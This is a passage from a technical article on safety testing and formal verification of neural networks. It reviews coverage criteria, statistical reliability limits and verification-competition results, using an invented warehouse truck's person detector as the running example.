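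Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, created 101 mutants, or versions with deliberately introduced mistakes, of a network that classifies small colour photographs. The standard test set killed 44 of them. Slightly altered test images, which did not change any of the original network's answers, killed 46. Some of the surviving mutants may work as well as the original, so the test set did not necessarily miss more than half of all real faults. The method also depends on whether the introduced mistakes resemble those developers make.

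### Neuron coverage and its successors

None of these substitutes tells the tester whether the chosen pictures have exercised the network thoroughly. Code coverage cannot do so either, since one picture can execute all the code. Pei and colleagues therefore proposed counting neurons. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one input in the test set T. With N as the set of all neurons, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, give a formula equivalent to this one:

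NC(T, t) = (number of neurons n with output(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) / |N|

For example, suppose that a layer has four neurons, and that three test pictures produce these outputs:

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, empty aisle | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B, empty aisle, brighter | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C, person standing | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0, picture A activates neurons 1 and 3, so coverage is 2/4, or 50%. Picture B activates the same two neurons, so coverage does not change. Picture C activates neuron 2, which raises coverage to 75%. With a threshold of 0.25, neuron 3 no longer counts and the same three pictures reach only 50%. With a threshold of 0.5, they reach 25%. Neuron 4 stays inactive in every case. It might respond to kneeling workers, or it might not respond to any image a camera could produce.

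K-multisection coverage also accounts for how strongly each neuron responds. The tester records each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data, divides that range into k equal sections, and counts the sections that the tests reach. If all four neurons ranged from 0 to 1 in training and k is 4, there are 16 sections. Neuron 1 reaches two, because 0.6 and 0.7 fall in the same section and 0 falls in another. Neuron 2 also reaches two, and neurons 3 and 4 reach one each, so coverage is 6 of 16 sections, or 37.5%.

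Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC, the criterion for ordinary code that requires tests to show each condition affecting a decision on its own. Their sign-sign coverage considers pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. Two test inputs cover a pair if the earlier neuron switches on or off between them, all the other neurons in its layer keep their on-off state, and the later neuron also switches. Coverage is the share of these pairs that the test set covers.

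In a small example from the same paper, three neurons in one layer compute the sums 0.4, 0 and −0.1 for one input, and −1, 2 and −1 for another. A sum of zero or more counts as "on", so only the first neuron switches. A neuron in the next layer goes from 0.8 to −14 and also switches, which covers the pair. But the first neuron did not cause this switch. The later neuron multiplies the three outputs by 2, −7 and 1 and adds the results, so if only the first neuron had changed, the sum would have dropped from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as on. The drop to −14 came from the second neuron, whose output rose from 0 to 2 while it stayed on. In ordinary code a condition is either true or false, so holding the other conditions fixed isolates one of them, but a neuron can change a lot while staying on. Sun and colleagues define three further criteria that account for the size of changes.

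Surprise adequacy measures how different a test input is from the training data, as the network represents it. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) describes two versions, both based on the outputs of a chosen layer. The likelihood-based version estimates how common similar outputs were in training. The distance-based version finds the distance from the test input to the nearest training input of the predicted class, then divides it by the distance from that training input to the nearest one of any other class. For example, a network might classify a picture of a kneeling worker as "no person". If the nearest "no person" training picture is 6 units away, and that picture is 3 units from the nearest training picture of a person, the surprise is 2. For an ordinary empty aisle it might be 0.2. Surprise coverage divides the range of these values into sections and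 counts how many the test set reaches.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

To support their case for neuron coverage, Pei and colleagues fed ten randomly chosen test inputs to each of their fifteen networks. The inputs executed every line of code in each network, but with an activation threshold of 0.75 they activated at most 33.1% of the neurons, and only 0.3% in the largest network. In a digit recogniser with 268 neurons, two images of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons on average, compared with about 46 for images of two different digits. Neuron coverage can therefore differ between test sets with the same code coverage, and it bears some relation to what the images show. These experiments did not test whether a set with higher neuron coverage finds more faults.

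Neuron coverage also depends heavily on a threshold that has no basis in safety. When Usman and colleagues raised the threshold from 0 to 0.75, coverage of a small digit recogniser fell from 100% to 23.81% on the same 10,000 test images. A developer required to reach 90% could do so by lowering the threshold.

Chen and colleagues found a flaw in earlier evaluations, which added adversarial examples to a test set and took the rise in coverage as a sign that the measure responds to faults. Adding any images raises coverage. In one trial, 5,000 ordinary images had a k-multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding another 5,000 ordinary images raised it to 64.50%, while adding 5,000 adversarial images instead raised it to 63.83%.

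They therefore compared test sets of equal size. For each of nine combinations of data set and network, they drew hundreds of sets with random proportions of ordinary and adversarial inputs, and checked whether coverage rose with the adversarial share. For k-multisection coverage, the correlation was at least moderate and positive in 3.45% of cases and negative in 44.83%. Likelihood-based surprise coverage did better, with at least a moderate correlation for five of the nine combinations, but it was sensitive to its settings. For the digit recogniser and one attack method, the correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.08 when Chen and colleagues lowered the upper limit of the surprise range.

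The truck will mostly meet ordinary pictures, so the result for sets of ordinary inputs alone is more relevant to it. Across these sets, none of the seven measures correlated even moderately with the share of inputs that the network got wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that many of the networks made few errors, so the sets' error rates differed little and a correlation would have been hard to detect.

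In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined whether coverage is related to robustness, a network's resistance to small changes in its input. They trained 25 image classifiers and created 75 more by retraining them with adversarial examples. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation, between −0.16 and −0.29, with a score that estimates how large a change is needed to alter a network's answer. This comparison used the same test images on different networks, so it could not show whether a better test set makes a given network safer. In a second comparison, more relevant to that question, they measured how much the adversarial examples raised coverage and how much retraining on them improved robustness, and found no positive correlation between the two.

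Yang and colleagues repeated and extended a 2020 experiment by Yan and colleagues, using four image data sets. They altered training images at random, for example by rotating or blurring them, and kept the misclassified ones that raised coverage. They then retrained the networks on growing collections of these images. Robustness did not rise steadily with coverage. In a further comparison, images that raised coverage were no more useful for retraining than misclassified images that did not, and none of the eleven quality measures differed significantly between the two.

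Gradient-based methods, which like DeepXplore use the network's own gradients to find damaging pixel changes, also caused significantly more misclassifications than the coverage-driven search. Yang and colleagues report that Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) combined the two approaches by rewarding a gradient method for activating more neurons, which made it worse at finding adversarial examples. But retraining with gradient-based examples did not repair the failures that the coverage-driven search had found, so a team that used only gradient methods would miss some problems.

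Most of these studies equate faults with adversarial examples, partly because software can produce them in large numbers. A factory camera is more likely to encounter glare or unfamiliar clothing than calculated pixel changes. The studies therefore do not show whether coverage helps to find faults caused by such conditions, and they give a developer no reason to treat high coverage as evidence of safety.

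Yuan and colleagues proposed a newer criterion, Neural Coverage, in 2023 to avoid arbitrary thresholds. It measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary, and how they vary together, across the test set. It outperformed older criteria in their experiments, but Kim, Humbatova and colleagues found that it lacks basic properties of a coverage criterion, including monotonicity, which means that adding tests never lowers coverage. For example, if two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

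Yuan and colleagues deal with this by ignoring any test that does not raise the coverage figure, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled the same test sets 20 times, and for one network the lowest result was 10.42% below the highest. The measure also has no upper limit, so a team cannot tell how much of the testing it has finished. One layer can also dominate the total, and in the networks Kim, Humbatova and colleagues examined, the last layer contributed over 89%.

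### Covering the operating domain

Counting situations instead of neurons, as Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka prefer, also shows developers which pictures to take next. They divide the operating domain into conditions, give each condition a few values, and record which combinations their pictures contain. The truck's list might have four conditions with three values each:

- Light: lamps, daylight, glare
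- Person: standing, kneeling, half hidden
- Clothing: grey, orange, navy
- Floor: dry, wet, glossy

There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 full combinations. With ten such conditions there would be 59,049, too many to photograph. Combinatorial testing reduces the number by requiring only that every combination of any t conditions appears somewhere in the test set. For t = 2, called pairwise or 2-way coverage, the four conditions form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, which makes 54 in total. One situation covers six of these at once, so at least nine situations are needed. Nine are enough if the developers choose them well:

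| Situation | Light | Person | Clothing | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamps | standing | grey | dry |
| 2 | lamps | kneeling | orange | wet |
| 3 | lamps | half hidden | navy | glossy |
| 4 | daylight | standing | orange | glossy |
| 5 | daylight | kneeling | navy | dry |
| 6 | daylight | half hidden | grey | wet |
| 7 | glare | standing | navy | wet |
| 8 | glare | kneeling | grey | glossy |
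| 9 | glare | half hidden | orange | dry |

Every pair of values occurs once. For example, situation 8 combines glare with kneeling, and situation 2 combines kneeling with orange clothing. But no situation has a worker who is kneeling, dressed in orange and in glare. If the network fails only when all three occur together, these nine situations will not reveal the failure. They cover 36 of the 108 three-way combinations, and covering them all takes at least 27 situations. Pairwise testing saves more situations when there are more conditions, since 15 situations are enough to cover every pair for ten conditions.

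In ordinary software, a tester can often treat one example of a combination as representative, but a network may recognise one kneeling worker in orange overalls and miss another who has turned away from the camera. Each combination therefore needs many pictures of different people, and how many is a statistical question. Coverage also depends on the list of conditions being complete. If nobody thought to include reflections from plastic wrapping, the developers can reach full coverage without testing them.

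Some researchers have tried to avoid listing the conditions to test by hand. According to Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, one method trains a second network to compress each picture into a few numbers, then applies combinatorial testing to those numbers. Its coverage correlates strongly with fault detection. But the numbers may not correspond to anything with a name, such as glare, so developers may not know what to photograph when coverage is low.

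A simulator can fill gaps in the test data by generating scenes that are dangerous or slow to photograph, such as a kneeling worker in glare, seen from a thousand different distances and angles. Because the simulator sets the worker's position, it can also supply the correct label for each image, which solves the oracle problem for simulated inputs. However, simulated images may lack the lens flare or sensor noise that would cause the network to make errors in the factory. They may also contain artefacts that cause failures that images from a real camera would not.

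Usman and colleagues studied an aircraft-guidance network whose test images came from a simulator. The tests achieved 62% k-multisection coverage (k = 10), compared with at least 85% for four networks tested on standard image collections. The researchers suggest that simulated images may exercise fewer neuron values. The networks also differed in design and purpose, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of simulation.

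### From recorded pictures to the closed loop

Testing on recorded pictures evaluates each output separately, but on the truck, an output can affect what happens next. Closed-loop testing includes this effect by having the network's output control a real or simulated truck, whose movement determines the next picture.

The sequence of errors matters even before the truck reacts. The developers require detection at 2 metres, and the truck needs 1.2 metres to stop, which leaves 0.8 metres to spare. At full speed, the truck travels 0.15 metres for each missed picture, so it can miss five in a row and still stop in time, but a sixth miss could cause a collision.

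Suppose that two networks each miss 2% of the pictures that show a person. The first network's misses are scattered, and it rarely misses two pictures in a row. The second recognises 49 workers out of 50 every time but misses the fiftieth throughout the truck's approach. The test on single pictures gives both networks the same result, but the truck is likely to hit someone only if it uses the second.

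Developers could find this difference in recordings by counting consecutive misses. Other failures appear only when the truck reacts. For example, its front may dip when it brakes, tilting the camera toward the floor so that the worker's head is out of the picture. If the score then falls below 0.6 and the software releases the brake, the truck moves forward again. A recording made at constant speed contains no pictures taken at that tilt.

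*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2020) compared testing on recorded data with closed-loop testing in a simulator for networks that steer cars. Testing on recorded data missed many safety violations that occurred in the closed loop, but large errors on recorded data always led to severe violations there. Results on recorded data were therefore a stronger basis for rejecting a network than for accepting one.

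Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated the comparison in *Model vs System Level Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* and extended it to a small radio-controlled car. The two kinds of test agreed better when the researchers looked at images from just before a failure and used accurate labels, so part of the gap may come from the choice of recordings and the quality of their labels. Both studies concern steering, where each small error shifts the car and changes its next view. The truck's detector only requests a stop, so its errors should accumulate less. Its developers would still need to test the whole braking sequence.

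### Choosing which pictures to label

The truck can record pictures faster than people can label them. Eight hours of driving at ten pictures a second produces 288,000 pictures, which would take one annotator 400 hours to label at five seconds each. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 studies, including work on three ways to reduce this labelling work. Testers can put the most promising pictures first, select a subset to label, or remove tests that seem redundant.

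One simple method ranks pictures by how uncertain the network is, so that annotators look at the most uncertain ones first. A score of 0.58, for example, is close to the truck's threshold, so a small error could have changed the decision. This method overlooks confident mistakes. If the network gives a picture of a kneeling worker a score of 0.05, that picture goes to the bottom of the list.

Surprise adequacy can find some of the pictures that a detector gets wrong with high confidence, because it compares them with the training data instead of relying on the detector's confidence score. However, it may also rank a picture of a glove covering the lens above every picture of a worker. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the distance-based version took about 15 minutes on average to compute for 1,000 test inputs, compared with about 3 minutes for the likelihood-based version. Disagreement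 between two detectors can also reveal confident mistakes, as long as the detectors don't share them.

Usman and colleagues suggest that developers can reduce a test set if a smaller one achieves the same coverage. Removing tests this way is riskier than adding them, because the rule would discard the only picture of a worker kneeling behind a pallet if it activated no new neurons. The experiments found little connection between coverage and faults, so developers have better grounds for removing near-duplicate video frames than for removing pictures just because they add no coverage.

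Selection also distorts the measured failure rate. Suppose the network is wrong on 1% of the 288,000 pictures, or 2,880, and the 1,000 top-ranked pictures include 300 of these errors. Annotators have found many useful examples for the developers to examine, but the 30% error rate greatly overstates how often the network fails on the truck. A random sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten errors but give a fair estimate of the rate over that day's driving. The developers need both sets and should keep the results separate.

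## What statistical tests and mathematical proofs can guarantee

A random sample of pictures gives the truck's developers a fair estimate of how often its network fails over a day's driving. A safety standard requires a broader claim, which also covers shifts the truck has not driven and pictures nobody has taken. Developers can work towards such a claim with statistics, using a long test without failures to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. They can also try mathematical proof, which covers a range of inputs at once.

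### Failure rates and the length of a test

IEC 61508 limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. For functions that work continuously, or that the machine needs more than once a year, the limits are rates per hour:

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

The truck's person detection has to meet performance level d, which covers the same range of dangerous failure rates as SIL 2. It must therefore have less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average.

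Engineers use these rates to check hardware, while the standard covers systematic faults through its development rules. Whether the rates also apply to a network is disputed. On a strict reading they do not, because a network that misses a kneeling worker in a picture gives that picture the same wrong score every time. The opposing argument is that the randomness comes from the factory. Nobody can predict when a worker will kneel in glare, so misses happen at some average rate, and that rate matters to the people in the aisle. IEC 61508 allows some of this reasoning, since an annex to Part 7 offers guidance on using a record of failure-free operation as evidence about existing software.

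If developers accept the rate as a target, they can calculate how long a test must last. Suppose the truck fails dangerously at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that a failure in one hour makes failure in another neither more nor less likely. Divide a test of T hours into n short slices. The chance of getting through one slice without a failure is about 1 − λT/n, and the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−λT). The developers choose T so that a truck with the unacceptable rate λ would pass the test only 5% of the time:

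e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

For a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, T is 3 million hours, or about 340 years on one truck. Testing against the upper limit would take 34 years for SIL 1 and 34,000 years for SIL 4. The result has 95% confidence, meaning that a truck with a failure rate at or above the limit would rarely pass, not that this truck's rate has a 95% probability of being below it.

A fleet of 1,000 trucks running day and night could collect 3 million hours in about four months. During that time, another system would have to protect people, such as a laser scanner that stops the truck, while the network's decisions are only recorded for comparison. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, assuming that the developers leave the network unchanged, though they would probably want to repair it.

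### Where the assumptions break

The formula requires independent trials, test conditions that match those in use, and software that does not change.

Video frames violate the first requirement, that trials be independent. The truck's camera takes 36,000 pictures an hour, so it records 3 million in 83 hours, but consecutive pictures, taken a tenth of a second apart, show almost the same scene. Suppose the developers test the software on 100,000 pictures of people, from 200 encounters with 20 workers, and it misses no one. For n independent trials without a failure, the upper limit on the chance of failure per trial is about 3/n. If each picture were an independent trial, the limit would be 0.003%. If each encounter counts as one trial, the limit is 1.5%. If a miss depends mainly on what the worker looks like, there are only 20 trials and the limit is roughly 15%.

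Distribution shift violates the second. Suppose the test runs in summer, when the sun never shines straight into the aisle. In winter, 1% of encounters involve glare, and the network misses half of the people in those encounters. It then misses 0.5% of all people, and no amount of summer testing would show this. Time in empty aisles does not help either, because the network can miss a person only when one is present.

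Retraining violates the third assumption, because the test hours count only for the old weights. If the manufacturer retrains every three months, even the fleet of 1,000 trucks never completes its four-month test.

### From pictures to encounters

The standard limits dangerous failures per hour, while a test set usually measures errors per picture. Converting one into the other requires knowing how the errors are grouped. For the invented truck, six misses in a row within 2 metres of a person could cause a collision. Suppose the truck meets someone in its path five times an hour, and that the network misses 2% of the pictures overall:

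| How the misses are distributed | Chance of missing the first six pictures | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Each picture independently | 0.02⁶ = 6.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One person in 1,000 always missed, other misses independent | about 0.001 | about 0.005 |
| One person in 50 always missed, no other misses | 0.02 | 0.1 |

If the network's misses were independent from one picture to the next, the truck would do better than SIL 4 requires. If one person in 50 is invisible to the network, the truck exceeds the SIL 2 limit by a factor of 100,000, and if one in 1,000 is invisible, by a factor of 5,000. Consecutive pictures look alike, so the independence assumed in the first row is unlikely to hold for a real network. Multiplying the error rates of single pictures can therefore make a dangerous detector look excellent.

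The developers therefore have to count encounters. At five encounters per hour, a limit of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour allows one failure in 5 million encounters. To show with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit, they need 15 million encounters without a failure.

### Evidence from before the test

Hand-written software posed the same difficulty long before companies put neural networks into machines. Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish failure rates below about 10⁻⁷ per hour in a practical amount of time.

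Developers can't avoid lengthy testing by building several versions of a program and multiplying their failure probabilities, because the versions may not fail independently. If two person detectors each miss one person in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. But experiments with separately written programs found more shared failures than independence would predict. Developers would therefore have to measure how often the versions fail together, which takes as long as testing the combined system. There is even less reason to assume that two networks trained on the same pictures fail independently.

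Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. An assessor starts with beliefs about how likely different failure rates are (the prior) and updates them with the test results. If the assessor initially treats all rates as equally plausible, the probability that a system survives another s hours after t hours without a failure is t/(t + s). A truck that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. A stronger prior improves these odds, but to justify an extremely low failure rate after a feasible test, the assessor would have to be almost convinced of it before the test began.

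In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed a way to use prior evidence without asking the assessor for a belief about every possible rate. In this approach, which became known as conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes a limited statement, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior that agrees with it.

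For example, an assessor might have 90% confidence, based on how the developers built the truck, that its failure rate is at most 10⁻⁷ per hour. The requirement is 10⁻⁶. The most pessimistic prior puts the 90% at exactly 10⁻⁷ and the other 10% just above 10⁻⁶, where a bad truck is hardest to expose. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the truck meets the requirement is:

0.9e^(−10⁻⁷t) / (0.9e^(−10⁻⁷t) + 0.1e^(−10⁻⁶t))

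With the prior evidence, the test reaches 95% confidence after about 830,000 hours, compared with 3 million without it. The fleet of 1,000 trucks would need five weeks to run that many hours. But if the assessor starts with only 50% confidence, the test takes about 3.3 million hours, so the prior evidence saves no time.

The method depends on the quality of the evidence behind the initial confidence figure. For hand-written software, that evidence comes from complete requirements, code review, traceability and structural coverage. These techniques work poorly on a trained network, so an assessor has little basis for claiming 90% confidence in a person detector before it has been used in a moving vehicle. Mathematical proof is one possible source of stronger evidence.

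### Proving a limit on a network's output

Formal verification checks whether a network's output stays within a safe set for every input in a stated region. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes the strongest result as either a confirmation that the property holds or a counterexample, an input for which it fails. Weaker methods give proven upper or lower limits, or a statistical margin of error.

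In an invented example, a tiny network sets the truck's speed as it approaches its charging station. The input x is the distance to a marker on the floor, from 1 metre before it to 1 metre past it (−1). The output y is a speed in metres per second. The network has two neurons, both with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

- h₁ = ReLU(x)
- h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5)
- y = h₁ − h₂

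The speed y must never exceed 0.6. With one input, a graph would show that this requirement is met, since the speed rises to 0.5 and stays there. The methods for larger networks follow the same steps without a graph.

Interval arithmetic carries the range of possible values through the network. If x lies between −1 and 1, then h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and h₂ between 0 and 0.5. Therefore y is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound exceeds 0.6, but it does not prove that the truck can go too fast, because the calculation combined the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂, and no single distance produces both.

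Splitting the region into cases reduces this error. For x between −1 and 0.5, the second neuron is off and h₁ is at most 0.5, so y is at most 0.5. For x between 0.5 and 1, the interval calculation still gives an upper limit of 1, because h₁ can reach 1 and h₂ can be 0. Cutting this part into five pieces, each 0.1 wide, lowers the limit to 0.6 in every piece and completes the proof with six pieces in total. For example, between 0.9 and 1, h₁ is at most 1 and h₂ is at least 0.4, so y is at most 0.6.

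The computation needed for this kind of splitting grows quickly with the number of inputs. Dividing each input's range into five pieces makes 3,125 boxes for a network with five inputs. For an image of 96 by 96 pixels, the number of boxes has more than 6,000 digits.

### Solvers that split neurons

Splitting the neurons' states often takes less computation than splitting the inputs. Once each ReLU neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is a set of linear equations, which are easy to solve. In the example, if both neurons are on, y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 exactly, and no further splitting is necessary.

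Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built on this in *Reluplex*, which extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. Their solver searches for an input that breaks the requirement. In the docking example, it would look for an x that makes y greater than 0.6. At first it would ignore the link between each neuron's input and output, so it might try x = 0.7, h₁ = 0.7 and h₂ = 0, which gives a speed of 0.7. But h₂ should be 0.2, and correcting it lowers the speed to 0.5. If such repairs keep failing at the same neuron, the solver splits the problem into one case with that neuron on and one with it off. If every case leads to a contradiction, no counterexample exists, so the requirement holds.

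Delaying the splits saves work, but the number of cases can still double with each neuron. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Huang and colleagues report that the problem is NP-hard even for simple limits on inputs and outputs, so no known method avoids very long running times in the worst case.

Most of the leading tools now use bound propagation, which encloses each undecided neuron between straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and h₂ never falls below 0.5(x − 0.5). Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

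y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 0.5(x − 0.5) = 0.75

The x terms cancel, so the limit of 0.75 applies everywhere in the region. It is lower than the limit of 1 from intervals because the lines account for both neurons depending on the same x. The lower line's slope of 0.5 is a choice. A slope of 0 would give a limit of 1, and a slope of 1 would give 1.5, so the tools search for the slopes that produce the lowest limit.

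Since 0.75 is still too high, the solver branches on the first neuron. When that neuron is off, y cannot exceed 0. When it is on, h₁ equals x, and a slope of 1 for the lower line gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Both branches are safe after a single split:

| Method | Pieces | Proven limit on speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, no split | 1 | 1.0 |
| Intervals, input split | 6 | 0.6 |
| Straight lines, no split | 1 | 0.75 |
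| Straight lines, first neuron split | 2 | 0.5 |

This combination of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound. A solver discards each branch as soon as its limit is low enough and splits only the others. A graphics processor can handle many branches in parallel.

### Aircraft advisories and the annual competition

The standard test case for such solvers is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and takes five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Because these inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write requirements in terms of them. For example, one property from *Reluplex* is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

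Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. Early solvers took between seconds and days per problem and did not finish some. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The tools proved that the property holds in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47, so a solved problem can mean that the network is unsafe.

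The competition's main track contained 3,373 problems from 24 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Second place went to Vibecheck, which solved 3,108 without a wrong answer. Its developers created it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code. The networks in the benchmarks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner's results on five of them show how uneven the picture is:

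| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | aircraft advisories | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| MetaRoom | classifying indoor objects | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | classifying road signs | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet | classifying photographs | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet16 | classifying photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

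The difficulty of a proof depends on the property as well as the size of the network. The winner proved every property of the largest network, but some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change. The overall solve rate is also a poor guide to results on a new industrial network, because the participants propose the benchmarks and vote on which ones count, and some developers trained their networks to make proofs easier.

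The benchmark closest to the truck's detector is a small version of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors. Its input images are 52 by 52 pixels. Each property holds if, under any small change to the pixels, at least one of the network's boxes still identifies the same object with sufficient confidence. The winner proved 66 of the 72 properties.

### How small the proven regions are

These image proofs cover very small changes. In MetaRoom, which simulates a robot's camera indoors, a typical property allows the camera to move by 0.01 mm or turn by 0.00025 degrees. A truck driving over a joint in the floor shakes its camera much more. For larger regions, the straight lines bound the neurons less tightly, so more neurons remain undecided and the number of branches grows.

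Developers can train a network so that proofs succeed more often, but this limits its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list such networks for a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. When each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255, one network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and a solver proved that 66.0% would stay correct under every such change. For changes of up to 8 steps, about 3% of the full range, the figures for the same network design were 57.2% and 35.5%. A person detector with accuracy that low would be useless on the truck, although detecting people is a different task from classifying these photographs.

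### What to prove about a person

A larger obstacle for the truck is expressing the requirement mathematically. This can be done for "the speed must not exceed 0.6", but nobody has a formula for "the picture contains a person". In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) point out that the specification of learned software has to include the data and the learning process as well as the code.

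Image benchmarks usually replace the missing formula with local robustness. The tester takes a labelled picture and asks whether the network gives the same answer for every picture within a small distance of it. For 2,000 test pictures, this gives at most 2,000 small proven regions. If a worker in dark trousers takes half a step to the side, many pixels change from the floor's colour to the trousers' colour, and the new picture lies far outside the region. Like a metamorphic test, local robustness concerns only consistency, so a solver might prove that the network misses the same kneeling worker throughout the region.

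One benchmark in the competition is an attempt to define the region in physical terms. A generator network takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the solver checks whether the estimate stays close to the original value. The region has five dimensions instead of thousands, one for each pixel value, and α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 problems, 8 with proofs and 12 with counterexamples. The truck's developers could try the same with a generator that produces pictures of people in aisles. Their proof would cover only the pictures the generator can produce, so they would still need evidence that these include everyone who might step in front of the truck.

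### When the proof and the device disagree

Many solvers work with exact real numbers, while a device rounds after nearly every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the sum is rounded back to 100,000,000. Subtracting before adding 1 gives 1. Two libraries that add up a neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore produce different scores from the same weights and picture.

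Jia and Rinard (2021) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that such differences can invalidate a proof. They adjusted the brightness of images until a solver could only just prove that no small change would alter the network's answer. They then searched the region that the solver had proved safe and found images that the running network classified differently, because its answers near the edge of that region depended on rounding that the solver had ignored.

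*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another. For 2026, the competition's organisers specified the software for checking counterexamples and accepted output differences of up to 0.0001 without a penalty. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that these changes make the results reproducible but do not settle which answer is right in borderline cases.

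The docking network's proven speed of 0.5 is 0.1 below the limit, and that margin is far more than rounding could add in such a small calculation. The proof still has to describe the network that the product runs, because converting a model to integer arithmetic for a small chip can change its outputs much more than ordinary rounding does.

The solver may also contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, and even the winner gave one. The organisers can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or they know the answer in advance. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, a type of image network, a tool named ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's creators had removed most problems with easily found counterexamples, so they warn that it may fail to expose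 faulty solvers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score is weak evidence that its proofs are correct. The organisers want solvers eventually to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### A neural controller for a cooling tower

Proof is more promising for small control networks, whose inputs are a few physical measurements. *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2023) examines one intended for cooling towers of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It would run on a programmable logic controller, the rugged computer that controls much industrial equipment. The network takes three temperatures and chooses a fan speed and one of three operating modes. It has four hidden layers of eight neurons and imitates a conventional optimising controller that needs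 more memory and computing power.

The researchers checked six kinds of property with three tools. PLCverif analyses the controller's program code, Z3 is a general-purpose solver, and nnenum is designed for neural networks. Some checks tested whether the network could reach each mode and range of fan speeds, so a counterexample, which showed that it could, was the desired result. Another check was used to find the borders where a slight change in temperature switches the mode.

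The safety-related results were mostly negative. In ventilation mode the fan should run at between 60% and 100% of full speed, but the tools found temperatures for which it did not. The researchers confirmed the fault by entering these temperatures into a simulator of the industrial controller. They also found a case in which higher temperatures unexpectedly made the network leave ventilation mode. The only property without a counterexample was that the network calculates its scores for the three modes without numerical overflow, which PLCverif established in 11 seconds.

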